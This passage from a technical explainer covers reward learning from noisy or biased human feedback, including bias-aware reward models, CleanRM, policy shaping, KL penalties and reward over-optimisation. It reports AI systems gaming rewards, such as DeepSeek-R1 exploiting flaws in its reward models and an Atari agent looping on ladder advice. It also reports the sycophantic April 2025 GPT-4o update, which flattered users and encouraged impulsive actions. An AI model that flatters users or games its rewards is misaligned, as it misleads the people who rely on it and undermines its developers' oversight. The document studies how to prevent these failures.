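The threshold θ is the bias score at which β equals one half, and $k$ sets how sharply β falls around it. The main experiment set θ to 0.4 and $k$ to 30, which makes β nearly a step function, falling from 0.998 at a bias score of 0.2 to 0.0025 at 0.6. The reward model then minimises $-\log\sigma(\beta g)$, where $g$ is its estimated reward gap in favour of the chosen answer.

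The researchers used a dataset of questions designed to trigger 29 cognitive biases, such as anchoring, in which an early piece of information has too much influence. They reduced each question to a sound answer and a biased one, and generated the labels themselves, three-quarters of which favoured the biased answer. They trained a reward model on these labels, used it to train a language model by reinforcement learning, and tested the language model on 2,900 new questions. The untrained model picked the sound answer 42.4 per cent of the time.

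| Biased labels for each sound label | Sound answers with β fixed at 1 | Sound answers with β set per label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

With β fixed at 1, three biased labels for every sound one give the biased answer an advantage of log 3, or about 1.1 units. Reinforcement learning then favours the higher-scoring answer almost every time, so only about 2 per cent of answers were sound even though a quarter of the labels were. Fixed values of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 did no better, since they rescale the advantage without reversing it. If the judge gives the biased choices a score of 0.6 and the sound choice 0.2, the one sound label outweighs the three biased ones and the sound answer leads by about 5.6 units.

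The judge has to assess the rater's choice and not just the question, because lowering β for a whole question discounts the raters who avoided the bias along with those who showed it. On a smaller dataset, the researchers lowered β whenever a question seemed likely to trigger a bias. The model then picked the sound answer 9.4 per cent of the time, about the same as with a fixed β (9.9 per cent). A version that scored only the chosen answer reached 54.6 per cent.

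The method depends on how well the judge recognises each bias. For the 21 biases that the judge detected with more than 85 per cent accuracy, the share of sound answers was more than 80 percentage points higher than in training with a fixed β. For the four that it detected with less than 55 per cent accuracy, the gain was at most one point. The method also required some correct labels. For each bias, the researchers used 20 labelled examples to check whether the judge's scores pointed the wrong way, and reversed them if so. They also chose $k$ and θ using validation questions with known answers.

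The constructed labels also made the task easier because every training question had labels for both answers, so once the judge had discounted one side, the model could still learn from the other. The result therefore depended mostly on the judge, and a model trained on the judge's verdicts alone might have done as well. Horter and colleagues did not test this, since they compared their method only with fixed and random values of β. In a real dataset with one label per pair, discounting a biased label leaves no other label for that pair, so the model has to work out the better answer from other pairs.

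Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism but argue that they reinterpret choices only where psychologists have long documented errors. Their experiments used questions with an accepted answer, so they do not show how a judge would handle questions of taste or values.

A separately trained reward model can also provide an independent check on the labels. *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control* (2026) tested its method with and without such a model. The version with the reward model did best at every rate of flipped labels up to 40 per cent. The flips didn't affect the reward model, so the test doesn't show what happens when a reward model shares the raters' mistakes.

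### A few clean labels

Pan and colleagues rely on a small set of labels that someone has checked, for example through expert review or repeated labelling. Their method, CleanRM, uses ratings of single answers as good or bad instead of comparisons. It estimates two error rates for each answer: μ, the chance that a good answer gets a "bad" label, and ν, the chance that a bad answer gets a "good" one. The loss for an observed "good" label is

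$$\frac{(1-\nu)\,L_{\text{good}}-\mu\,L_{\text{bad}}}{1-\mu-\nu}$$

where $L_{\text{good}}$ and $L_{\text{bad}}$ are the plain losses for each label. The loss for an observed "bad" label swaps the roles of the two labels and the two error rates. If both rates equal ε for every answer, this is the correction of Ray Chowdhury and colleagues.

To estimate the rates, a small network first guesses μ and ν for each answer. CleanRM uses these guesses to convert the observed label, written as 1 for good and 0 for bad, into a corrected one:

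$$\frac{\text{observed label}-\nu}{1-\mu-\nu}$$

The method then uses optimal transport to match the corrected labels to the clean ones with the smallest total mismatch. The mismatch between two items is larger if their labels differ or their texts are less alike. Training adjusts the network to reduce the total, so answers that resemble a clean "good" example tend to get corrected labels near "good".

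In each of three datasets, Pan and colleagues kept 5 per cent of the training labels clean and flipped some of the rest, at rates that varied from answer to answer. The table shows how well each reward model predicted clean test labels, where a score of 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | −0.19 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
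| Unbiased loss with a single flip rate | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| Best competing method | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.77 |
| CleanRM | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.80 |

Much of the gain over using a single flip rate came from estimating a separate rate for each answer. Several competing methods still had smaller average absolute errors than CleanRM. The better reward model also made the chatbot safer after reinforcement learning, with Qwen3-8B's safety score on HarmBench, a test of responses to harmful requests, reaching 0.79 with CleanRM and 0.67 without a correction.

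The flips were again artificial, and the "clean" labels were the datasets' original ones. The experiment therefore shows that CleanRM can undo added noise, but not that it can find the errors already in those datasets.

Qu and colleagues point out that a small set of clean labels can be correct and still fail to represent people's preferences as a whole. Their method, which uses no clean labels, scored slightly higher than a version guided by clean labels in five of six settings. The people who check the labels may also want different things from the people who use the chatbot. If the checkers value practical help and many users want reassurance, CleanRM will estimate a high error rate for the users' ratings and correct them towards the checkers' preference.

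## How can a separate reward hold a learned one in check?

To correct an error that most raters share, a trainer needs information from outside the labels, such as a few checked answers. A second reward function can supply some of this information. It might be the score in a game, a program that tests whether code runs, or a hand-written rule. It will sometimes conflict with the reward learned from feedback, so the system needs a way to weigh the two.

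### Weighing two noisy estimates

Suppose feedback suggests that a trip to the kitchen is worth $h$, while a separate reward puts it at $g$. The designer looks for a value $r$ that stays close to both, by minimising

$$(r-h)^2+\lambda\,(r-g)^2$$

where λ sets the cost of departing from $g$. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$r=\frac{h+\lambda g}{1+\lambda}$$

With $h$ = 4, $g$ = 1 and λ = 2, $r$ is 2.

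The right λ follows from Bayes' rule if $h$ and $g$ both equal the true reward plus a normally distributed error, and if all values of $r$ were equally plausible beforehand. The negative logarithm of the posterior is then, apart from a constant,

$$\frac{(r-h)^2}{2\sigma_h^2}+\frac{(r-g)^2}{2\sigma_g^2}$$

Multiplying this by $2\sigma_h^2$ doesn't move the minimum and gives the first expression with $\lambda=\sigma_h^2/\sigma_g^2$. So λ = 2 is correct when the feedback has twice the variance of the separate reward. If the variances are 2 and 1, the combined estimate has a variance of 0.67, which is lower than that of either source alone.

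This result assumes that both rewards use the same scale, that their errors are independent and average zero, and that the designer knows how large the errors are. It fails when raters share a bias. Suppose the trip is really worth 1, but a shared bias raises the raters' average to 4. As the designer averages more answers, the variance of $h$ falls, and λ falls with it. The estimate rises from 2 after one answer to 3.5 after ten and 3.94 after a hundred, so extra feedback gradually removes the restraint. A designer can prevent this by adding a fixed amount to the variance of $h$ to allow for bias. If that amount is 4, λ never falls below 4 and the estimate never rises above 1.6.

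If the two rewards share errors, the formula understates the variance of the combined estimate. When the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the actual variance is 0.98, hardly better than using $g$ alone, but the formula still gives 0.67. The formula also gives the same variance however far apart the two rewards are. If $h$ = 40 and $g$ = 1, the combined estimate is 14, although errors of the assumed size would almost never produce such a gap. In that case, the designer should question the assumptions instead of averaging.

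### Adding approval to a task reward

Knox and Stone (2010), in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, combined TAMER, a method of learning from button presses, with ordinary reinforcement learning. In TAMER+RL, a person's presses train a model $\hat H$ of what they approve of. A program uses this model while it learns from a task reward, which alone defines the goal.

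*Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2012) compares four ways of using $\hat H$, each with an adjustable weight $w$.

| Method | How the program uses the approval model |
|---|---|
| Reward shaping | Adds $w\hat H$ to the task reward |
| Q augmentation | Adds $w\hat H$ to each action's estimated long-term value, both when choosing and when learning |
| Action biasing | Adds $w\hat H$ to the estimated value only when choosing |
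| Control sharing | Takes the action that $\hat H$ rates highest with probability $w$, and otherwise makes its own choice |

They tested the methods on two standard problems, driving a car up a hill and balancing a pole on a cart. Action biasing and control sharing worked best, beating both learning from the task reward alone and following $\hat H$ alone on each problem. Reward shaping, the most obvious method, made no significant difference on the pole problem even at its best tested weight.

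Knox and Stone conclude that approval should guide which actions the program tries, and that the program should learn the value of those actions from the task reward. Bad guidance then wastes some attempts, but the program can still learn that those attempts earned little reward. If approval enters the learned values, it can change the goal. Golivand, Shindo and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Allied Relational Reinforcement Learning*, give an example from a simplified Atari game in which a kangaroo climbs ladders to reach its baby. They raised the value of going up whenever the kangaroo was on a ladder. The program had learned to play almost perfectly without this advice, but with it began climbing down so that it could climb up again.

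In most of the methods, Knox and Stone also reduced $w$ after every attempt, so the program eventually relied on the task reward alone. This limits the damage from bad feedback but removes the influence of good feedback about anything the task reward omits. If the dish-carrying robot earns points only for dishes, an owner can scold it for crossing the rug, but it will start crossing it again once $w$ is close to zero.

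A later version lets the trainer step in at any time. The approval model gains influence in situations where the person has recently given feedback and loses it when they stop, so the owner would have to keep scolding the robot to protect the rug. This version did better than the task reward alone, but each condition had only three training runs, and one of the researchers was the trainer.

### Policy shaping

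Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013), in *Policy Shaping*, don't convert approval into reward at all. They treat "right" and "wrong" as statements about whether an action was the best one available. The designer specifies a consistency $C$, the probability that such a label is correct. If an action has received Δ more "right" labels than "wrong" ones, the probability that it is the best action is

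$$\frac{C^{\Delta}}{C^{\Delta}+(1-C)^{\Delta}}$$

Each extra "right" multiplies the odds by $C/(1-C)$, which is 4 at $C$ = 0.8, about 1.2 at 0.55 and 1 at 0.5. This simple version treats each action separately. For their experiments, Griffith and colleagues assumed the teacher has one best action in mind, so a "right" for one action also counts against the others.

Meanwhile, the program estimates from the task reward how likely each action is to be best. It keeps a range of plausible long-term values for every action, samples from these ranges many times and counts how often each action wins. It then multiplies the two sets of probabilities and rescales them:

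$$\pi(a)\propto\pi_{\text{task}}(a)\times\pi_{\text{feedback}}(a)$$

Suppose experience with the task reward gives the short path a probability of 0.7 and the detour 0.3, but the owner has called the detour "right" three times and "wrong" once. With $C$ = 0.8, the feedback alone gives the detour a probability of 0.94, and the combined probability is 0.87. With $C$ = 0.55, the feedback alone gives 0.60 and the combined probability is 0.39, so the robot still favours the short path. Feedback dominates where the robot has little experience. As experience accumulates, the task reward dominates instead, unless the labels have accumulated too.

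Griffith and colleagues tested this on small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger, with a simulated teacher that labelled every action. In the table, 0 means no improvement over learning from the game's points alone, and higher is better.

| Method | Pac-Man, all labels correct | Pac-Man, 55% correct | Frogger, all labels correct | Frogger, 55% correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy shaping | 0.77 | −0.01 | 0.45 | 0.02 |
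| Action biasing | 0.58 | −0.33 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Control sharing | 0.34 | −2.87 | 0.07 | −0.32 |
| Reward shaping | 0.54 | −0.47 | 0.11 | 0.00 |

When labels were barely better than chance, they made almost no difference to policy shaping's performance. But the comparison favours policy shaping, because it received the true value of $C$, while the researchers tuned the other methods for perfect labels and didn't retune them. In a follow-up test with 55 per cent of labels correct, action biasing worked best with the weight on feedback set to zero. Much of policy shaping's advantage therefore came from knowing how reliable the teacher was.

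The researchers also gave policy shaping the wrong $C$ when 80 per cent of labels were correct. Assuming 55 per cent removed nearly all the benefit, while assuming 100 per cent made learning faster than the correct value did. The second result seems to contradict the finding of Ghosal and colleagues that overestimating people's reliability is the worse mistake. The likely reason is that only the difference between the two counts matters here. At $C$ = 1, the program follows whichever label is more common, and in a tiny game with frequent labels the majority is usually right. The program also ignores the task reward wherever one label has a majority, so that reward no longer provides a check. Griffith and colleagues warn that overestimating $C$ can worsen the policy when feedback is rare.

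### Obedience and unreliable advice

Other designs choose between the two sources at each step instead of combining them. In *Explore, Exploit or Listen*, Lin, Harrison and colleagues (2017) trained a program to find objects in a copy of the game Minecraft, with a simulated adviser. The program relied more on the advice when its own predictions of reward were poor. In one version, it also relied less on the advice when the advice kept contradicting its own choices. With advice no better than a coin flip, the program did about as well as one that received no advice. The check for contradictions didn't clearly help, and it seemed to cancel the benefit of advice as the advice became less accurate. Such checks plausibly have this weakness because a learner that discounts advice that contradicts its choices will also discount valid corrections.

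In *Improving interactive reinforcement learning*, Cruz, Magg and colleagues (2019) studied a simpler safeguard they call learner obedience, which is the probability that the learner follows a piece of advice. A simulated robot learned to wipe a table, with a reward of 1 for finishing and −1 for a fatal mistake. Another program, already trained on the task, offered advice on a quarter of the steps.

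Perfect advice helped a great deal, even when the robot followed only a quarter of it. When the advice was poor, the robot did much better following a quarter of it than following all of it. Advice that was right 75 per cent of the time was not significantly better than no advice, and giving it more often slightly lowered the reward. Small differences in accuracy mattered, since the robot did about as well with 80 per cent accurate advice as it did alone, and about as well with 95 per cent accurate advice as with perfect advice.

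One bad move can ruin an attempt at this task. A robot that follows six pieces of advice makes no errors 18 per cent of the time if each piece is 75 per cent reliable, and 74 per cent of the time if each is 95 per cent reliable. Policy shaping tolerates more errors because it accumulates labels before relying on them, whereas this robot acts on each piece of advice separately.

A robot with a fixed obedience level discards good and bad advice at the same rate. Following a quarter of the advice has the same effect as receiving a quarter as much, so following less advice helps only because the robot's own policy, trained on the task reward, makes more of the decisions. Cruz and colleagues suggest starting obedience high, lowering it as the robot gains experience, and raising it again in unfamiliar situations. They didn't test this, and all their advisers were programs.

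### Instructions with unknown meanings

A task reward can also help a robot work out what a person's signals mean. Najar, Sigaud and Chetouani (2020), in *Interactively Shaping Robot Behaviour with Unlabeled Human Instructions*, consider a teacher who points or gestures to a robot that doesn't know which action each gesture stands for. The robot records the gesture it sees in each situation. When the task reward makes an action more likely in one of those situations, the robot becomes more likely to interpret the gesture as that action. It can then use this interpretation in other situations. At each step, it follows either the gesture or its own policy, whichever more clearly favours one action over the next best.

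In a simulated maze, a robot learning from the task reward alone needed about 25,000 steps before 99 per cent of training sessions succeeded. The table shows how many steps it needed when it also received instructions. In the middle column, some of the instructions were wrong. In the last column, the instructions were correct, but the robot also received "correct" or "wrong" feedback on every step, and some of that feedback was mistaken.

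| Share of errors | Errors in the instructions | Errors in the added feedback |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,011 steps | 39 steps |
| 10% | 5,325 steps | 48 steps |
| 30% | 11,566 steps | 135 steps |
| 50% | About 24,000 steps | 809 of 1,000 sessions failed |

When half the instructions were wrong, the robot did about as well as it would have without any. Feedback that was wrong half the time did far more harm. The robot solved the maze every time with just the task reward and correct instructions, but adding this feedback made most sessions fail.

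The design explains why the task reward couldn't hold the feedback in check. Each piece of feedback changes the policy by the same fixed amount, however much the robot has learned. The task reward changes the policy only when the outcome differs from the robot's prediction, so its influence fades as predictions improve. The robot also has no estimate of how reliable the feedback is. In policy shaping, setting the consistency to 0.5 would have made the same feedback harmless.

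In Najar and colleagues' maze experiment, the task reward compensated for missing feedback. When the teacher commented on only half of the possible moves and gave no instructions, the learner never solved the maze from feedback alone, but it succeeded in every session when it also received the task reward.

A correct task reward can still mislead the robot about what a person means. When two routes are equally short, the robot may learn one while the teacher points along the other, and so attach the wrong meaning to the gesture. When the teacher gave instructions in only a tenth of the maze, 219 of 1,000 sessions failed for this reason. Correct feedback solved the problem. The teacher in these sessions was simulated. The researchers also tested a real robot, but one of them acted as the teacher and there was no task reward.

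### Treating a written reward as evidence

All of these methods take the task reward as the final authority, although a person wrote it and may have forgotten something. In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues treat the written reward as fallible evidence of what its designer wanted. They assume that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in the environment they had in mind. If $\tilde r$ is the written reward and $r$ the true one, then

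$$P(\tilde r\mid r)\propto\exp\big(\beta\;\mathbb{E}[\,r(\text{trip})\mid \text{robot follows }\tilde r\text{ in the design environment}\,]\big)$$

This is the noisy-rational model again, with written rewards as the options. Bayes' rule then gives a posterior over the true reward.

Suppose a designer tests the dish-carrying robot in a room without cables on the floor, and writes a reward that doesn't mention them. That reward provides no evidence about whether driving over a cable should carry a penalty of 0 or 10, so each possibility keeps its prior probability, here 50 per cent. In a new room, driving over a cable would save one unit of time. A robot that takes the written reward literally drives over the cable, but one that uses the posterior calculates an expected loss of four units (1 − 0.5 × 10 = −4) and goes around.

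Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the idea on simulated maps containing lava, a terrain that was absent when the designer chose the reward. The robot planned for the worst of the plausible rewards, and it crossed lava far less often than a robot that took the written reward literally. Such caution could also make the robot avoid new terrain that is a useful shortcut, and it depends on the robot recognising the terrain as new.

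This approach implies that a designer should weigh the two rewards differently in different situations. The formula at the start of this section gives the separate reward a single variance. If that reward is evidence only about the situations its designer considered, its variance should be small in those situations and large elsewhere. An owner's objection to the cables should then count for much more than an objection to a route the designer tested carefully. Methods that fade out human feedback at the same rate everywhere can't make this distinction.

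### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

An update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model showed what can happen when a new feedback signal outweighs an existing reward. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI released the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

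OpenAI's update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considered these ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. But OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together reduced the effect of its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

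Two changes can together outweigh the primary reward even if neither does alone. Suppose the primary reward favours a candid answer over a flattering one by 1 unit, while one change favours flattery by 0.6 and another by 0.5. The candid answer still scores higher with either change alone, but with both, the flattering answer leads by 0.1. Training then makes flattery more common even though the primary reward hasn't changed. Testing each change separately would not reveal the problem.

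This is OpenAI's own account, and it doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes, but it fits the evidence that people often rate agreement highly. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* reports that expert testers had also raised concerns about the model's behaviour before the release. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That might reduce the reward for momentary flattery, but a user can remain satisfied with bad advice for a long time.

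### Combining checkable rewards with preferences

For mathematics and programming, developers can check answers with a program, which gives them a reward that no rater can sway. They still need human preferences for clarity, tone and questions without a definite answer. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, describes one way to combine the two. In the last stage of training, the model received rule-based rewards on reasoning problems and scores from reward models on general requests. The company used the preference-based rewards only in the final 400 of the stage's 1,700 steps, because it found that longer training with them could lead the model to exploit their flaws. In one such run, the reward rose while the model's results on programming problems got worse.

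Limiting how long a model trains on a learned reward is a crude restraint, similar to fading out $\hat H$. Developers usually also apply a KL penalty, which reduces the reward as the model moves away from the starting model. Neither method prevents a well-written wrong answer from scoring higher than a correct one while the learned reward is in use.

*Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) lets a correctness checker set the range within which a reward model can score an answer. For instance, wrong answers to a mathematics problem might score between −0.1 and 0.1, and correct ones between 0.9 and 1.1. The reward model decides only where an answer falls within its range. This prevents a wrong answer from outscoring a correct one, whereas simply adding a point for correctness to the reward model's score would let a persuasive wrong answer with a score of 3 beat a terse correct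 one with a score of 1. On mathematical reasoning tests, the combination did better than the checker or the reward model alone.

The ranges protect correctness only when the model has given both right and wrong answers to a prompt. Some training methods, including DeepSeek's, rescale the rewards for each prompt to a standard spread. If every answer is wrong, this stretches the small differences between them until they count as much as the difference between right and wrong would. The model can learn something from problems it can't yet solve, but what it learns depends entirely on the reward model, which may favour the most convincing wrong answer.

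The checker can also be wrong. If it rejects a correct answer because of an unusual format, the ranges prevent the reward model from correcting the mistake, no matter how many raters would have recognised the answer as correct. A checker can also miss the same errors as the raters. In the programming experiment by Wen and colleagues, the training reward came from the same kind of simple tests that the human evaluators relied on.

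## Does keeping a language model close to its starting point guard against bad feedback?

For most chatbot requests, nobody can write a program that checks the answer. Developers can still use the KL penalty to keep the model close to the one it started from, called the reference model.

Let $\pi$ be the model in training, $\pi_0$ the reference model and $r(y)$ the learned reward for an answer $y$. For each prompt, training tries to maximise

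$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]-\lambda\,D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_0)$ over the new model's answers, so this objective equals

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(y)+\lambda\log\pi_0(y)\big]+\lambda H(\pi)$$

where $H(\pi)$ is the entropy of the new model's answers. The penalty therefore acts as a second reward, λ times the reference model's log-probability for the answer, plus a bonus for variety. Many papers write β for λ, but it isn't the rationality level.

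To find the best policy, add a multiplier μ for the condition that the probabilities sum to one, and set the derivative for each $\pi(y)$ to zero:

$$r(y)+\lambda\log\pi_0(y)-\lambda\log\pi(y)-\lambda+\mu=0$$

This rearranges to

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\,\exp\big(r(y)/\lambda\big)$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving the same equation for $r(y)$ gives the reward that DPO uses, apart from a constant.

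Without the penalty, the best policy gives the highest-scoring answer every time, even if the reward is perfect. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse. They point out that with the penalty, the optimal policy $\pi^*$ has the form of a Bayesian posterior, with the reference model as the prior and $\exp(r/\lambda)$ as the evidence. Maximising the objective is the same as minimising the KL divergence from $\pi$ to $\pi^*$, so training approximates a whole distribution, which helps explain why the model stays fluent and varied.

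This posterior is a distribution over answers, not a belief about what people want. The parameter λ sets how strongly the reward counts as evidence, but the formula doesn't tie λ to the raters' reliability. Korbak and colleagues take the learned reward as given and acknowledge that their interpretation offers little guidance on choosing settings such as λ.

### One wrong reward

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, with reference probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. All three have a true reward of 1, but the reward model mistakenly gives the third a 3.

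| λ | First answer | Second answer | Third answer | Average learned reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 1.20 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.26 | 0.23 | 1.46 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.45 | 1.90 | 0.41 |
| 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.86 | 2.72 | 1.58 |

The learned reward more than doubles while the true reward stays at 1. Overrating an answer by $e$ multiplies its odds relative to correctly scored answers by $\exp(e/\lambda)$, so halving λ squares the multiplier. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) likewise finds that the influence of an imperfect reward grows exponentially as λ falls.

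The penalty would have the same effect if the reward of 3 were correct. A model trained with λ = 2 would give the third answer less than a quarter of the time even if that answer really were three times as good.

The penalty also protects less against an error when the reference model already gives the overvalued answer often. Suppose that λ = 1 and raters overvalue a flattering answer by two units. If the reference model gives that answer 30 per cent of the time, training raises its probability to 76 per cent. If a string of gibberish has the same excess reward but a reference probability of one in a million, its probability rises only to about seven in a million. The penalty therefore guards well against strange text that happens to fool the reward model, but poorly against biases that raters share, such as a liking for long, confident or agreeable answers, if the reference model already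 writes that way fairly often.

### When true quality falls as learned reward rises

Over-optimisation occurs when training keeps raising the learned reward after true quality has started to fall. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurements of this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human judgements are expensive, they measured true quality with the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They used these scores to label 100,000 comparisons, always marking the higher-scoring answer as better. After training smaller reward models on most of these labels, they optimised language models against the smaller models.

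They used reinforcement learning and a simpler method called best-of-$n$, which generates $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest learned reward. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the true reward followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d\,(\alpha-\beta d)\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

where α and β are constants fitted to the results. For best-of-$n$, quality peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$, and beyond $\alpha/\beta$ it is worse than at the start. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of $n$ up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better true scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models barely beat chance.

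The KL penalty let the model reach a higher learned reward at a given KL divergence, but did not improve true quality at that divergence. Gao and colleagues compared its effect to that of stopping training early, and switched it off in all their other experiments. They caution that the result may depend heavily on the training settings. This finding fits the formula for $\pi^*$, which gives the highest *learned* reward for its KL divergence but guarantees nothing about the true reward. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) adds that stopping at a chosen KL divergence is an implicit form of regularisation. These experiments support limiting the model's distance from its starting point, by whichever means.

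The labels contained no mistakes, as was also the case when Christiano and colleagues saw endless Pong rallies, so over-optimisation can happen without bad feedback. This design can't measure the further damage that occurs when raters share a bias.

Later work found the same curve in training without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's judgements to measure quality, and found that the formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results well. It also reports that models with a small KL budget rely more on simple features such as length. A tight limit may therefore make length bias worse, perhaps because writing more is among the smallest changes that raise the score.

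*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that, under general conditions, true reward changes direction at most once as optimisation gets stronger. If so, a developer who saw quality begin to fall could stop, knowing that it wouldn't recover. But this can't hold for every pair of learned and true rewards. If answers with learned scores of 0, 1, 2 and 3 have true values of 0, 1, 0 and 1, a model that moves gradually up the learned scores gets better, then worse, then better again.

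### How far is it safe to move?

More comparisons should make the reward model reliable over a wider range of answers. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, calculate how much further they let a model move. In their theory, the true rewards of possible answers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. With $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$, the gain in true reward is at most

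$$\sigma\sqrt{2\,\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The two terms reflect two limits. The budget restricts how selective the model can be. The data cover at most $2M$ answers, and the best of $N$ draws from a normal distribution is only about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ above the mean. The budget should therefore grow in line with $\log(pM)$, so collecting ten times as many comparisons justifies only about 2.3 more units of KL divergence.

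The researchers tested this with between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, using a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people. For their smallest learned reward model, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in the best true reward, $\log M$ explained 99.0 per cent, and a straight line in $M$ explained 57.1 per cent. The pattern held when noise changed a third of the labels, though the fit was looser.

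Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted answers that a fixed model had already written, and left tests with human preferences and full training to later work. Their noise was also unbiased. If raters share a bias, a larger KL budget lets the language model shift further toward it, however many comparisons there are.

### Rare, enormous errors

A small KL divergence limits how much a model changes on average, but a rare change can greatly affect the average reward. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that this can make a KL penalty useless when the learned reward is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential.

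Suppose the reference model has probability $1/t^3$ of writing an answer with a learned reward above $t$. A new model writes such answers with probability $10/t$ and otherwise behaves as before. This raises the average learned reward by at least 10, however large $t$ is. At $t$ = 1,000, the new model gives an extreme answer one time in a hundred, and its KL divergence from the reference model is 0.15. At $t$ = 1,000,000, it does so one time in 100,000, and the divergence is only 0.0003. If the extreme scores are all errors, the answers are hardly better than before.

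With normally distributed rewards, this trick would move the model much too far from its starting point. Giving answers that score 1,000 standard deviations above the mean one time in a hundred would require a KL divergence of about 5,000 units.

Kwa and colleagues also prove a reassuring result. Suppose the learned reward is the true reward $V$ plus an error $X$ that is light-tailed and independent of $V$. The weight in $\pi^*$ then splits into two factors:

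$$\exp\big((V+X)/\lambda\big)=\exp(V/\lambda)\,\exp(X/\lambda)$$

At any λ, training therefore favours true reward as strongly as it would without the error. If true reward is also light-tailed and has no upper bound, it rises without limit as λ falls.

To see which case applies, they examined two open reward models. The scores for 16,000 passages written by a chatbot looked roughly normal, and those for random strings were mostly consistent with light tails. They also searched for strings with unusually high scores. Using the best one they found 1 per cent of the time would add 13.35 units of KL divergence and raise the average reward by about 0.02. They can't rule out worse strings, because they searched only a tiny part of the possibilities.

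If reward models are light-tailed, the reassuring result seems to conflict with the drop in quality that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the errors aren't independent of quality, so the answers that the reward model most overrates tend to be bad. In their view, the KL penalty alone can't explain why RLHF works as well as it does.

A trainer can prevent the heavy-tailed failure by capping the reward, but the cap can cause other errors. For example, a stock-trading program with capped rewards would receive the same penalty for every loss beyond the cap, however large.

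### Charging more for large changes

Another remedy is to replace the KL divergence with a measure that rises faster when an answer becomes much more common. The chi-squared divergence averages the probability ratio itself instead of its logarithm:

$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}-1\right]$$

In the heavy-tailed example, the $\chi^2$ divergence is about 100,000 at $t$ = 1,000 and 100 million at $t$ = 1,000,000, so it grows as the KL divergence shrinks. If the learned reward has standard deviation $\sigma_r$ under the reference model, its average can't rise by more than $\sigma_r\sqrt{\chi^2}$.

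Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use this limit to bound the damage from a faulty reward. They assume that the learned and true rewards have a correlation ρ in the situations that the starting policy meets. Measured in standard deviations, the learned reward is then ρ times the true reward plus an unrelated error with variance $1-\rho^2$. Optimisation can raise the average error by at most $\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\chi^2}$, so

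$$\text{true gain}\;\ge\;\frac{1}{\rho}\Big(\text{learned gain}-\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\Big)$$

For example, with ρ = 0.8, χ² = 1 and a learned gain of 0.9, the true gain is at least 0.375. The bound holds for any error with that correlation, including one that many raters share, but a trainer who never sees the true reward cannot measure ρ directly.

Laidlaw and colleagues also use a penalty that compares how often the new policy and the starting policy reach each combination of state and action, whereas the usual penalty compares the actions they take in each state. In a simulation of diabetes care, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the starting policy in its actions, but the patient's glucose ended up far outside the healthy range. The table shows the median true reward over five runs, where higher is better. The traffic and glucose figures are in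 thousands.

| Penalty | Traffic control | Pandemic policy | Glucose control | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| Starting policy, no training | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| Chi-squared on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 |
| KL on states and actions | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – |
| Chi-squared on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – |

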